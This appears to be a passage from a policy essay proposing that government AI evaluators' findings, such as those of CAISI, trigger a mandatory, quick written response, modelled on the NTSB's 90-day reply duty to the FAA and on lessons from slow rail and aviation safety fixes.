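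In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Prisoners facing execution had asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, a purpose for which it had not approved them, and the agency had refused. The Court's reasons were sound, since an agency has to choose where to use its staff and judges are badly placed to second-guess those choices. But Congress can still set limits on an agency's discretion, and courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, such as replying to a letter.

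### A duty to answer

Congress requires the secretary of transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to any safety recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (49 U.S.C. 1135). The secretary must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. If the department accepts, the reply must include a timetable, and if it refuses, the reply must include the reasons. The public can read both the recommendation and the reply. The Federal Aviation Administration normally writes the replies on aviation.

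The duty requires the government to decide within 90 days and give its reasons, even if it decides not to act. FDA policy also set a 90-day limit for Guidant's annual report, but this was an internal target for reading the report, and the agency did not have to tell anyone the outcome.

The NTSB then rates each reply as acceptable or not and keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied. By its own count, recipients have acted acceptably on roughly 80% of its recommendations over the years. That number is encouraging but doesn't prove that the deadline works. A revised training leaflet counts as much as a costly new device in every cockpit, and the number includes recommendations to companies and states, which this law doesn't require to reply.

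A regulator can also reply politely to a warning and leave the danger in place. The NTSB first urged automatic controls to prevent train collisions after a crash in 1969. American railways finished installing them in 2020, and only because Congress had ordered it after another crash in 2008. For well over a decade before the collision near Reagan National Airport, the NTSB asked the FAA to require cockpit equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them, and the FAA replied without requiring it.

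The more important limit for AI is that the law's deadline applies only to formal recommendations from the NTSB, most of which follow an accident. Nobody had to respond to the tower staff's working group, the pilots who filed voluntary reports or the 85 close encounters in the data. A similar AI law would be easy to avoid, because CAISI's superiors could tell it not to make formal recommendations, or to pass on its concerns in conversation. The law would work better if any finding above a set level of severity automatically required a response by a deadline.

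Ninety days would also be too long. The June order allows at most 30 days for testing, and Fable was on sale for three days before the government shut it down. Within a few days, an official could state provisionally whether anyone had assessed the finding and whether the release could go ahead in the meantime, then send the reasons later. If a finding were too dangerous to publish, the full answer could go to the developer and the relevant committees of Congress.

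The NTSB can also criticise the FAA because the two agencies do not answer to the same boss. Congress separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could judge the department's agencies freely. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary would be the natural person to answer CAISI's findings, because the department's export controls are the strongest power that officials have used against an AI model so far. But the secretary also oversees CAISI, and so could soften a finding before having to reply to it.
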